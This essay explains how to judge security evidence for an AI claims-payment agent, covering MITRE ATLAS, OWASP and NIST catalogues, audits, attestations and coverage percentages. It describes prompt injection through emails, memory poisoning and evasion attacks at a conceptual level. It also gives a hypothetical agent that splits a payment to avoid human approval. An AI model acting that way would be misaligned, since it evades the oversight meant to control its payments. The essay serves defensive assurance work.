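# What threat catalogues and third-party audits show about the security of AI systems

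## What it means to assure the security of an AI system

Security assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system will withstand attack. The field is older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from software engineering, product certification and accounting. An AI system here means a trained model together with the software, machines and people that put it to use.

Organisations that buy, insure or oversee AI systems can seldom examine them from the inside, so they rely on documents. Some of these documents map a supplier's defences onto a threat catalogue, a structured public list of ways to attack a class of systems. Others report the work of outsiders who have examined the supplier or attacked its product with permission. How much a document should change a reader's belief that a system is secure depends first on what the document claims and what the claim is about.

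Suppose that the risk committee of an insurer is considering an AI agent, a program built on a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. This one reads claims emails and can issue payments. Its supplier has sent the committee a file with four things in it:

- a map of the supplier's defences onto MITRE ATLAS, a threat catalogue for AI systems;
- a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls (the measures that should prevent, detect or correct a security failure);
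- a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the way an organisation governs its AI work;
- a two-page summary of a red-team test, in which skilled people attacked the agent with permission. They made 300 attempts and none succeeded.

### Claim, evidence, argument

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), from the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". By this definition, one can assure a specific claim about a system, but not the system in general. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property of the system stays within certain limits. It should also specify how much uncertainty is tolerable, how long the claim applies, and under what conditions.

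The claim "the agent is secure" fails on every count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, gives a longer list of what a top-level claim should identify: the versions of the system and the model, the tools, the operating domain, the authority structure and the criteria for acceptable risk. Most of this list also applies to an agent without a body. For the insurer, a usable claim might be that, during the first year, at most one in a thousand hostile emails from outsiders will cause the agent, in the version and with the permissions the insurer will use, to issue a payment outside the insurer's rules. The committee may want a different number, but it needs one, or at least some idea of what it would tolerate.

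Evidence is the data offered in support of the claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument explains why the data bear on the claim, and people tend to leave it out. For example, "300 attempts, no success" supports "the agent will resist fraudsters" only if the testers tried the sorts of things fraudsters will try, attacked the version that the insurer will run, and would have noticed a success. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish a valid argument, whose conclusion follows if all the premises are true, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. Stating those three premises brings the red-team argument much nearer to being valid, but it is sound only if they are true, and the number of attempts doesn't show whether they are.

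The standard does not cover the assurance of a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, which is what the insurer would be buying. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on assurance for systems of AI agents, gives a reason to expect problems here. Traditional assurance cases, which are written arguments from evidence to a claim, assume a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and a managed process of change. All three assumptions are weaker for systems in which AI tools produce some of the evidence and make some of the changes. The vocabulary still works for these systems, but the parts of a claim that concern versions and duration matter more than they would for a braking system, for example.

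### Four things a claim can be about

A claim about the security of an AI system can refer to any of four things. Suppose, as is common, that the insurer's supplier licenses the language model from an AI developer rather than training it.

| Object | In the insurer's case | A claim about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The licensed language model | The model does not follow instructions hidden in text that it should only read |
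| Application or agent | The model plus its prompts, tools, memory and payment permissions | No email can bring about a payment outside the insurer's rules |
| Infrastructure | Servers, networks, stored data, passwords and keys | No outsider can obtain the key to the payment system |
| Organisation | The supplier's staff, routines and decisions | A second person reviews every change to the agent's permissions |

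These claims can be true or false almost independently of one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. In one of its examples, a model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but still enables harm as part of an agent that chains together many tool calls. A refusal test on the model alone involves no payment tool, so it provides little evidence about payments.

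Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk if the surrounding system has strong controls. For example, the insurer's agent might be safe to use even if its model is quite gullible, as long as ordinary software outside the model checks every payment against the policy and the bank details on record.

Brundage and colleagues give another example, this one about infrastructure. A company can run a well-built public interface, with authentication, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, but leave the storage of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of those protections. At least two developers of leading models have lost research secrets to theft.

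The paper concludes from such cases that auditors should treat the whole company as their main unit of audit. That seems right for a regulator worried about everything an AI developer might do. It is less obviously right for a buyer of one agent, because it can also be a mistake to judge one product by the company as a whole. A supplier can review every change on schedule and still approve one that lets an attacker in. The insurer should heed Brundage and colleagues' further point that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

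### Security and safety

Security is resistance to an adversary, a person who wants a bad outcome and adapts to whatever stands in the way. Safety is the absence of harm from any cause, including error and bad luck. The insurer has a safety problem if the agent misreads a decimal point and pays £12,000 on a £1,200 claim, and a security problem if the agent follows a payment instruction that a fraudster put in an email. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the AI system reads, and the system follows them.

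An agent's past operation is decent evidence about accidents, since next month's ordinary emails will resemble last month's. It is poor evidence about attacks, because an agent that goes wrong on one wording in a million will have almost no failures in its logs until a fraudster finds that wording and uses it every time.

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit should cover into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security such as theft of a model or of user data, and social effects such as addiction. Of these, only misuse and theft require an adversary. But an agent's unintended behaviour can resemble an attack. For example, the insurer's agent, told to clear a backlog, might find that it can split a £9,000 payment in two to stay below the sum at which a person must approve it. Nobody has attacked the system, so by the definitions above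 this is a failure of safety, but to whoever guards the payment system it looks like an employee abusing legitimate access. Much the same measures help against both: narrow permissions, limits enforced by software outside the model, and logs that the agent cannot alter.

The claim suggested earlier covers only what an outsider writes in an email, so it doesn't cover the split payment. If the committee cares about every improper payment, whatever the cause, it needs a wider claim, and a red-team test with outside attackers will support only part of that claim.

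### Tests, audits, attestations and certificates

The four documents in the file come from different kinds of work, and suppliers use the names for that work loosely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines them more strictly. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. In an audit, someone gathers relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. Attestation comes later, when someone issues a statement that the requirements are fulfilled, based on a decision that they are. Certification is attestation by a third party, and a declaration is a supplier's attestation about its own product.

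*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, an introduction from the American standards institute NIST, points out that testing does not include an attestation, although it can be the basis for one (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). The red-team summary, for example, gives a result, but unless the test was based on a requirement, nobody has found that the result is good enough.

AI researchers more often speak of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use the term for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Such an evaluation does not need a pass mark. They use "verification" only for checking whether a specific claim is true, and audits, as they describe them, combine evaluation and verification.

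Accountants use "attestation" differently from ISO. In an attestation engagement, as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines it, someone other than the accountant measures the subject against the criteria, and the accountant then concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. A SOC 2 report is an attestation in this sense, while the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is one in ISO's sense. A committee that records both as "attested" fails to distinguish an opinion on the supplier's account of its controls from a finding that something meets a standard.

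It also matters who did the work. ISO/IEC call an activity first-party if the provider of the object performs it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does (the insurer, for example, or a firm it sends), and third-party if the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An activity remains first-party when an external body performs it on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control. The ATLAS map is presumably the supplier's own work. The committee cannot classify the red-team test until it knows who chose the targets, who could stop the work and who wrote the two pages.

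### How much assurance

IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) defines two levels of assurance that accountants can give. The levels differ in engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. This work may also rely more on questioning staff and less on testing controls.

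Limited assurance ranges from just above a level that is clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. Because this range is wide, the practitioner's report has to summarise the procedures. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance has a set percentage, and IAASB considers that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify the level they aim for. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because practitioners test selectively and use judgement, internal controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

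A grade of assurance describes confidence in a conclusion about particular information, measured against particular criteria. An auditor can therefore give reasonable assurance that a supplier's controls met their criteria without giving any assurance that the agent will withstand prompt injection. More work against the same criteria would not provide that assurance, since the IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one grade are unsuitable for the other. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but omits its heating element, which is not a suitable basis for confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

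### Enough evidence, and of the right kind

Auditors must also judge whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for financial audits from the US regulator of company auditors, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality. Quality depends on relevance, meaning how closely the evidence relates to the assertion under test, and on reliability, which depends on the evidence's source and how it was obtained. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less as the quality improves, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If 300 attack attempts all used methods that no competent fraudster would bother with, another 3,000 like them would not help the committee judge whether the system is secure.

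Several of the detailed rules in PCAOB's standard transfer to AI with little change:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and what auditors obtain directly is more reliable than what reaches them through others.
- Questions to the company's staff are never enough on their own to show that a control works.
- An auditor who picks out particular items to examine, because they look suspicious for instance, cannot project the results to the whole population. Attack prompts that a tester chose by hand are a selection of this sort.
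- Observation of a process shows how it ran at that moment, and people may behave differently when someone is watching.

*How well is the opinion of your company’s performance supported*, a trade-press article from CFO Dive, reports that PCAOB staff have warned auditors that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, and vice versa. The insurer's file has this problem. The red-team summary is the only document that reports an attempt to make the agent misbehave, but it reached the committee through the party that wants the sale. The accountant and the certification body are more independent of the supplier, but what they examined is less relevant to whether an email can trigger a payment.

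The committee also cannot just add the four documents together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on one another, share a cause of failure or are valid under different conditions. In the insurer's case, the shared cause could be a list of systems that the supplier's own staff drew up. The ATLAS map, the accountant's work, the certification audit and the red-team test may all have started from that list, and if it left out the payment tool, all four may have left it out too.

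## What an entry in a threat catalogue establishes

The first document in the insurer's file maps the supplier's defences onto MITRE ATLAS. To judge how much this mapping shows, the committee needs to know how an attack gets into ATLAS. Suppliers may also cite the Top 10 lists from the non-profit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) or NIST's taxonomy of attacks. These catalogues include an attack because someone has shown that it works or because experts think it is important. Inclusion doesn't require evidence of how often the attack happens, or of whether it would work on a system that nobody has attacked yet.

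### How MITRE builds ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. A *tactic* in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a model. A *technique* is a method of reaching that goal. Some techniques have sub-techniques. Prompt injection, for example, can be direct, where the attacker types instructions into the system, or indirect, where the attacker leaves them in something the system will read. A *mitigation* is a security concept or class of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. A *case study* describes one attack in terms of the techniques it used.

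Practical DevSecOps' *MITRE ATLAS Framework Guide* explains that each ATLAS case study is labelled either "incident", for an attack seen in the wild, or "exercise", for work by a red team or researchers. Vendors often call all the case studies "real-world", but the total includes exercises, so it is not a count of attacks seen in the wild.

The catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021. At that point, 14 of the 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two of today's tactics are native to ATLAS. AI Model Access concerns how much access an attacker has to a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on. Much of an ATLAS map can therefore concern stages of attack that are relevant to any company with computers.

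ATLAS has grown quickly. The row for September 2025 below comes from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the row for November comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. The tactics and techniques for May 2026 come from MITRE's data file for release 2026.05 (2026).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
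| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 (August 2026) |

The last figure for case studies comes from EC-Council, a training body, which also gives ATLAS 170 techniques. CyberDefenders' count shows that this is roughly the total with sub-techniques included. Much of the disagreement between secondary pages comes from whether they count sub-techniques. MITRE's files for releases 2026.05 and 2026.07 have the same modification date (MITRE, 2026), so the counts probably did not change between them.

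The number of entries in a threat catalogue depends on how finely the editors divide an idea and on what their contributors have been studying, so more entries do not mean proportionally more danger. In September 2025 MITRE, working partly with the security company Zenity, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to its threat catalogue, nearly all about AI agents. Three of the 15 cover a single idea, planting false or hostile content in an agent's context: one general entry, one for the agent's long-term memory and one for the current conversation.

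Anyone can propose an entry. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for help with the latest phase of work, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The organisations include banks such as JPMorganChase and Lloyds, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. They see a lot of attacks, but some of them also sell protection against attacks. That is a reason to be careful about inferring an attack's importance from its inclusion, though not a reason to doubt that the attack works.

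### What the maturity grades prove

MITRE (2023) described ATLAS as resting on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. Since September 2025, the data have also included a field for "technique maturity", which grades the evidence behind each technique:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
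- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

A laboratory result is enough for the lowest grade, so the requirement for entry is looser than the description from 2023 suggests. Such a result establishes that the attack works under conditions the researchers arranged, which may have included full access to the model or the absence of a defender. A demonstration on a realistic system removes much of this artificiality, although testers may try attacks that no criminal would find worth the effort. A realized grade establishes that at least one criminal or spy thought the technique worth using, but the definition does not require that it succeeded.

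A technique needs only one incident to get the top grade, and further incidents don't change it. The definitions don't provide for lowering a grade once vendors have fixed the weakness that the attacker used. A technique may be graded only "feasible" because it is new, or because its victims never noticed the attack or never told anyone.

Cunningham and Dotter say that users can prioritise between emerging and mature threats with a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity. The filter is useful for this as long as users remember that MITRE is grading the evidence that an attack exists. A committee that reads the three grades as low, medium and high risk will overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

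### How OWASP chooses and ranks its ten

OWASP publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), and the order of the entries appears to reflect their risk. Until 2026, that order was based purely on judgement. ReversingLabs reports that hundreds of practitioners gave their views on what mattered most, and the project turned those views into a list.

For the 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built classifiers to categorise the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to be assigned a category. OWASP (2026) says that this tested the community's expertise against real incidents. However, the incident data count for only a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for three-quarters, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A rank is therefore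 mostly expert opinion, adjusted for recorded frequency.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differ most where it matters to the insurer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false output that looks credible enough to act on, was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and ended up seventh.

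If OWASP applied the weights to ranks, they don't quite explain the order. Prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident data, would average 3.5 or worse. Sensitive information disclosure, the only entry on which Invicti says the vote and data fully agree, would average 2 if it came second on both, and so would rank above prompt injection, which OWASP lists first. Either OWASP weighted something finer than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or someone decided the final order by judgement.

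OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams fighting prompt injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom bothered with prompt injection, or if victims kept quiet about it. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws that people have found in products, and a company that loses money through its own agent has no obvious reason to file a report. Invicti goes further than the data allow when it concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

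Even a list ranked wholly by incidents would not give a probability. Turning the 6,639 classified records into a rate would require knowing how many LLM applications were running, for how long, and how many attacks on them failed, and nobody has those figures. The incidents also mix safety with security, since misinformation can do harm without any attacker.

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and vendors. SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* reports that people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute sat on the board that reviewed it. This is a respectable way to collect opinion, and the ranks are best read as opinion. The insurer's claims agent falls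 under both the LLM list, which covers the model as a component of an application, and the agentic list, which covers a model that acts, with tools and memory.

Agreement between the catalogues is weaker corroboration than agreement between independent sources would be. OWASP maps its LLM list onto MITRE's ATLAS, and Zenity, which helped MITRE write the ATLAS entries on agents, publicly backs the OWASP list. When the same attack appears in both, the two listings may reflect the views of some of the same people.

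### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), does not rank or grade the attacks it lists. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues drew on a review of the research literature, conversations with experts and their own research. They aimed to include the attacks that researchers have studied most and that currently work. The field has produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021, and they do not claim that their list is exhaustive. They leave out failures that involve no attacker, and leave ordinary cyberattacks on the servers that run AI systems to older taxonomies.

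The catalogues first separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They also note the stage of a system's life at which each attack occurs. The remaining criteria concern the attacker.

The attacker's *goal* can be to deny people the use of the system (an availability breakdown), make it perform wrongly in the attacker's favour (an integrity violation), or extract restricted information (a privacy compromise). With generative AI, the goal can also be to get round the owner's restrictions on the system's use (misuse enablement).

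*Capability* is what the attacker can control. Poisoning a model can require control over some of its training data. Other attacks need only query access, the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. Indirect prompt injection needs resource control, the taxonomy's term for the ability to change something the system will read.

*Knowledge* is how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, in a black-box attack little or nothing, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system fares against the worst possible adversary. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

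This may be the most useful of the three catalogues for a buyer, even though it offers no ranking, because its categories of capability are conditions the buyer can check. The insurer's agent reads claims emails, so anyone who can email it has the resource control that indirect prompt injection requires. Someone who wants to steal from one insurer would find it much harder to poison the licensed model's training data. The committee can work this out in an afternoon without knowing how often either attack happens.

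The taxonomy also covers the limits of defences. Cryptographers can prove that some algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms. People adopt defences because they seem to work, and Vassilev and colleagues call designing them an inherently ad hoc and fallible process. New defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack that their designers did not foresee. Current defences against indirect prompt injection don't give full protection, so system designers may have to assume that some injections will get through and limit what the model can then do.

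Readers can learn from a mitigation listed in an ATLAS entry that a class of technology can help, but not whether a particular supplier's version of it stops a determined fraudster.

### Possibility, likelihood and exposure

Readers tend to run together three different statements about an attack. The attack is *possible* if it has worked, or could work, on some system under some conditions. Its *likelihood* is how often attackers will try it on systems like the reader's in a given period. The reader's *exposure* is whether this particular system meets the conditions for the attack and, if so, how large a share of attempts would succeed. The harm depends on the last two together:

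expected successes per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose fraudsters send the insurer 500 hostile emails a year. If one in a thousand causes the agent to make an improper payment, the insurer should expect one such payment every two years. If one in twenty does, it should expect 25 a year. The catalogue entry for prompt injection is the same in both cases. It is also the same whether a supplier has excellent defences or none, so the committee cannot use the entry alone to tell such suppliers apart. The claim suggested earlier for the insurer, that at most one in a thousand hostile emails will cause an improper payment, is purely about exposure.

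Knowing that an attack is possible is even less informative for language models than for other systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, if a model has any probability of some undesired behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it does not eliminate those prompts. If so, almost every unwanted action is possible for almost every model, and the practical questions are how much effort it takes to find the prompt and what the model can do afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues still think testing before deployment is worthwhile, because it can make attacks harder than many attackers are willing or able to attempt.

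### Two entries worked through

Two techniques at opposite ends of the maturity scale show how little a grade establishes. The grades here come from applying MITRE's definitions to the evidence described, so a reader with money at stake should check them against the current release.

The ATLAS technique "Evade AI Model" covers inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model give a wrong answer. A case study that MITRE described in 2023 involved an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million. By MITRE's definition, this case is enough to grade the technique as "realized".

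*Existence.* The question is closed. Someone did it to a working government system, and the losses were large.

The $77 million in this case will interest other criminals, but one case doesn't show how often such attacks happen or succeed. To estimate that, the committee would need to know how many organisations rely on face checks, how many of those have been targeted by criminals, and how many attempts failed.

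*Exposure.* The insurer's agent reads emails and has no camera, so the attack on the tax authority cannot affect it. But the technique covers much more than that incident. If the insurer also used a model to spot doctored photographs of damaged cars, a fraudster could try to evade that model, and the same entry would apply. Its "realized" grade would be based on an attack against a quite different kind of system, so it would not show how well the photograph model resists evasion. The broader a technique, the more easily one incident can give it the top grade, and the less the owner of any particular system can learn from that grade.

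In the technique "Infer Training Data Membership", an attacker queries a model and works out from its answers whether a particular record was in its training data. Researchers have shown that this works, and MITRE defines "feasible" as the grade for a technique supported only by research evidence.

An entry in a threat catalogue establishes that an attack exists and works on models and data that researchers chose, often collections of images. A commercial system may give an attacker much less information.

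*Likelihood.* The absence of known incidents is weak evidence that nobody attempts this attack, because its queries can look like ordinary use and a victim could easily miss them. The grade therefore doesn't establish that the attack never happens. A better reason to expect few attempts is that an attacker can usually make little money from learning that a certain person's record was in a data set. This could change if the records were about a particular disease, for example.

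The insurer's exposure to this attack depends on whether the supplier trained the licensed model further on the insurer's past claims. If the supplier uses the model as it came, it has not added the insurer's claimants to the training data, and an attacker has little to find. If it did train the model on those claims, the attack becomes a real possibility, and the committee should ask about differential privacy, which adds randomness during training to limit how much any single record can affect the result.

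Differential privacy, unusually, offers a mathematical guarantee. In its original form, the model's output can multiply an attacker's odds that a given record was in the training data by at most *e*^ε, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 1, the odds can rise by a factor of about 2.7. But Vassilev and colleagues note that developers often choose large values to keep the model accurate, and that the 2020 US census used 19.61. That value allows a factor of more than 300 million, so the guarantee on its own means very little. They therefore recommend also measuring the actual leakage with test attacks. The answer "we use differential privacy" is thus incomplete without the value of ε and the results of such a test.

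So an insurer whose supplier trained a model on the insurer's claims could be more exposed to the feasible attack than to the realized one. In that case, sorting the supplier's map by maturity would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

### Why a list of attacks is still worth having

The best defence of a catalogue is that it is meant to stop people from forgetting known attacks, so nobody should expect it to provide probabilities. A team that builds a claims agent may think carefully about passwords and never ask who can write to the agent's memory. ATLAS has an entry for this, so a team that works through the list will at least have to consider it. It hardly matters for this purpose whether an attack is feasible or realized, because asking about it takes little time.

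A shared vocabulary also helps the people involved understand one another. Vassilev and colleagues observe that terms for attacks on AI differ between communities. If the supplier, the red team and the insurer's own staff all use ATLAS names, the committee can see whether the testers tried the attack that the supplier says it defends against. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks onto nine other frameworks and fixes the version of each, so that these comparisons still work when somebody renames an entry.

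I think this reply succeeds, as far as it goes.

A threat catalogue covers only the attacks that have been added to it. ATLAS had no entry for poisoning an agent's memory until September 2025, but attackers could have used the technique before then. Vassilev and colleagues also argue that defences have to work against unforeseen attacks as well as those in the literature.

A committee gets the most from an entry by turning it into questions about the system it is buying. For prompt injection, the insurer could ask which of the texts the agent reads can be written by an outsider, and what would stop a payment if the agent obeyed one of them. The supplier can answer both questions, and a tester can check the answers. The insurer can't get these answers from a row in the supplier's map that pairs "prompt injection" with a product name.

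## What it means to claim that threats are covered

A supplier that has mapped its defences onto ATLAS can calculate its coverage, which is the percentage of the catalogue's techniques for which it has a control, a detection or a test. Suppose the insurer's supplier reports coverage of 91%.

The committee can't interpret this number until it knows what the supplier counted, and there is no agreed rule for what to count. In February 2026, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) still listed what it means to have "coverage" of a technique among the questions that MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense would study that year.

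### Listed, installed, tested, effective

"Covered" can mean at least four things:

| Meaning | What it asserts | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The supplier has named a control against the technique | The map itself |
| Installed | The control is running in the version the customer will use | Settings and logs from that version |
| Tested | Someone tried the technique, and the control stopped or noticed it | A dated record of the attempts and their results |
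| Effective | The control holds against a capable attacker who knows about it | Adaptive attacks, which the testers design for this control and revise when they fail |

An installed control may have no chance of working. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The tool was running and receiving data, but the search could never have found anything because such logs don't contain file hashes.

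A control can also pass its test and still fail against an attacker who makes a small effort. A rule that looks for the hash of one malicious program will catch that program every time, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense points out that an attacker can easily evade the rule by recompiling the program, which changes the hash. Similarly, the supplier's filter for prompt injection might catch all 50 English phrases in its test but miss the same instructions in Welsh.

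A threat can be counted as covered if a control detects it, even if nothing prevents it. For example, if an insurer's agent pays a fraudster and an alert reaches a person an hour later, the coverage map may list that threat as covered even though the insurer has lost the money.

Without further evidence, the committee should read the 91% as "listed".

### How the percentage changes when the catalogue does

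The supplier's 91% could come from controls for 60 of the 66 top-level techniques that ATLAS contained in September 2025. ATLAS has grown since then, so the same controls would now cover a much smaller percentage.

| ATLAS release | Top-level techniques | Coverage with controls for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 66 | 91% |
| November 2025 | 84 | 71% |
| May 2026 | 101 | 59% |

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also gives 84 for November 2025. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a vendor's guide, still gave 101 in August 2026. So coverage fell by about 32 percentage points between September and May, although the supplier's defences did not change.

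This calculation assumes that MITRE kept all 60 techniques and that the supplier's controls still match them, which may not be true. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A supplier that had listed plug-in vetting as its control for that technique would need to check whether vetting still covers it under the new name. The calculation also assumes that the 60 controls do nothing against the techniques MITRE added. If some of the controls do help, the supplier can raise its percentage by editing the map, again without changing its defences.

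To get back to 91% coverage of the newer release, the supplier would need controls for 32 more techniques. Continuing to quote the September 2025 release would take much less work. The committee should therefore ask which release the map uses, especially since ATLAS now has a new release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter.

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions, changes more slowly, with two major versions a year, but mappings to it also go out of date. In April 2026 MITRE split one of its tactics, Defense Evasion, in two. Release notes from the security vendor Sumo Logic, *June 4th, 2026* (2026), record new tags on 89 detection rules to match the change.

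### Why 95% can mislead

Suppose a supplier does better, with tested controls for 95 of 100 techniques. The 95% figure gives each technique the same weight, although attackers use some far more often than others. If the insurer gets 500 hostile emails a year, 400 of them try prompt injection, and prompt injection is one of the five techniques without a control, then 80% of the attacks meet no control. Techniques also differ in the harm they do, but ATLAS's entry for finding out which family of models a system uses counts as much as its entry for misusing an agent's tools.

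Weighting techniques would help, but no single set of weights would suit every organisation. Sundar describes a plan to score ATT&CK techniques by how often they appear in vendors' threat reports and by how much defenders can do about them. The centre doesn't intend to publish a fixed ranking, because organisations face different threats.

Each technique also has many variants. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks whether a rule tagged with a technique detects every meaningful way of performing it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026) proposes two measures to replace the plain green square on a coverage heatmap. *Implementation coverage* is the number of behaviourally distinct ways of performing a technique that a detection can observe. *Detection quality* is how robust and precise the underlying signals are. One case study summarised in the Center's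 *Blog Posts* applies these measures to the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state. It reports that high technique coverage can hide gaps in both.

An attacker needs only one method to work. If a fraudster tries 20 separate ways to attack the agent, and each fails 95% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody blocks the fraudster after the first few.

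But attack paths usually have several steps, which can help the defender. If an attack must get through three steps and the controls stop half of the attempts at each one, only one attempt in eight succeeds. A gap matters when the attacker can also complete every other step on the path. A supplier that checks every payment in ordinary software outside the model might leave much of ATLAS uncovered and still protect the insurer's money better than a supplier with 95% coverage and no such check.

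A list of techniques is a poor way to find attack paths. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites a better starting point, the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A system with all three can be exploited through prompt injection. An agent that reads strangers' emails, looks up claimants' records and sends replies has all three, however many of the listed techniques its defences cover.

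### What coverage amounts to in ordinary security

Companies have used ATT&CK long enough for researchers to check what coverage means in practice. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines three commercial products that watch an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Such products rely largely on rules that describe suspicious activity, and analysts tag each rule with the techniques they think it detects. The paper compares the tags on the products' rules, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK.

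| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Counting only rules the vendor scores as high-risk | no score | 25% | 26% |

Half of the coverage at Splunk and Elastic came from rules that the vendors gave low or medium risk scores and that analysts are less likely to act on. Carbon Black grades its rules by severity instead of risk, and counting only the high-severity rules reduced its coverage to 46%.

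Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, usually for a decent reason. The known ways of detecting 21 of them don't work well, often because they raise too many false alarms. Another 8 happen on other people's platforms, such as when an attacker reads about the victim on social media. A vendor could get close to 100% coverage only by adding bad rules, so a very high figure should make a buyer a little suspicious.

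Virkud and colleagues also compared how vendors label the same threat. They found 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups, that were named in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of these, no two products shared any technique tag, and the tags agreed completely for only one. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two vendors may be detecting different behaviors of the same malware.

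Their comparison of individual rules is more informative. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule for detecting suspicious uses of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, and the two rules differ by one command option. Elastic tags its rule as detecting control of a hacked machine, while Splunk tags its rule as detecting data theft. Nearly identical rules therefore count as coverage of different threats on the two vendors' maps.

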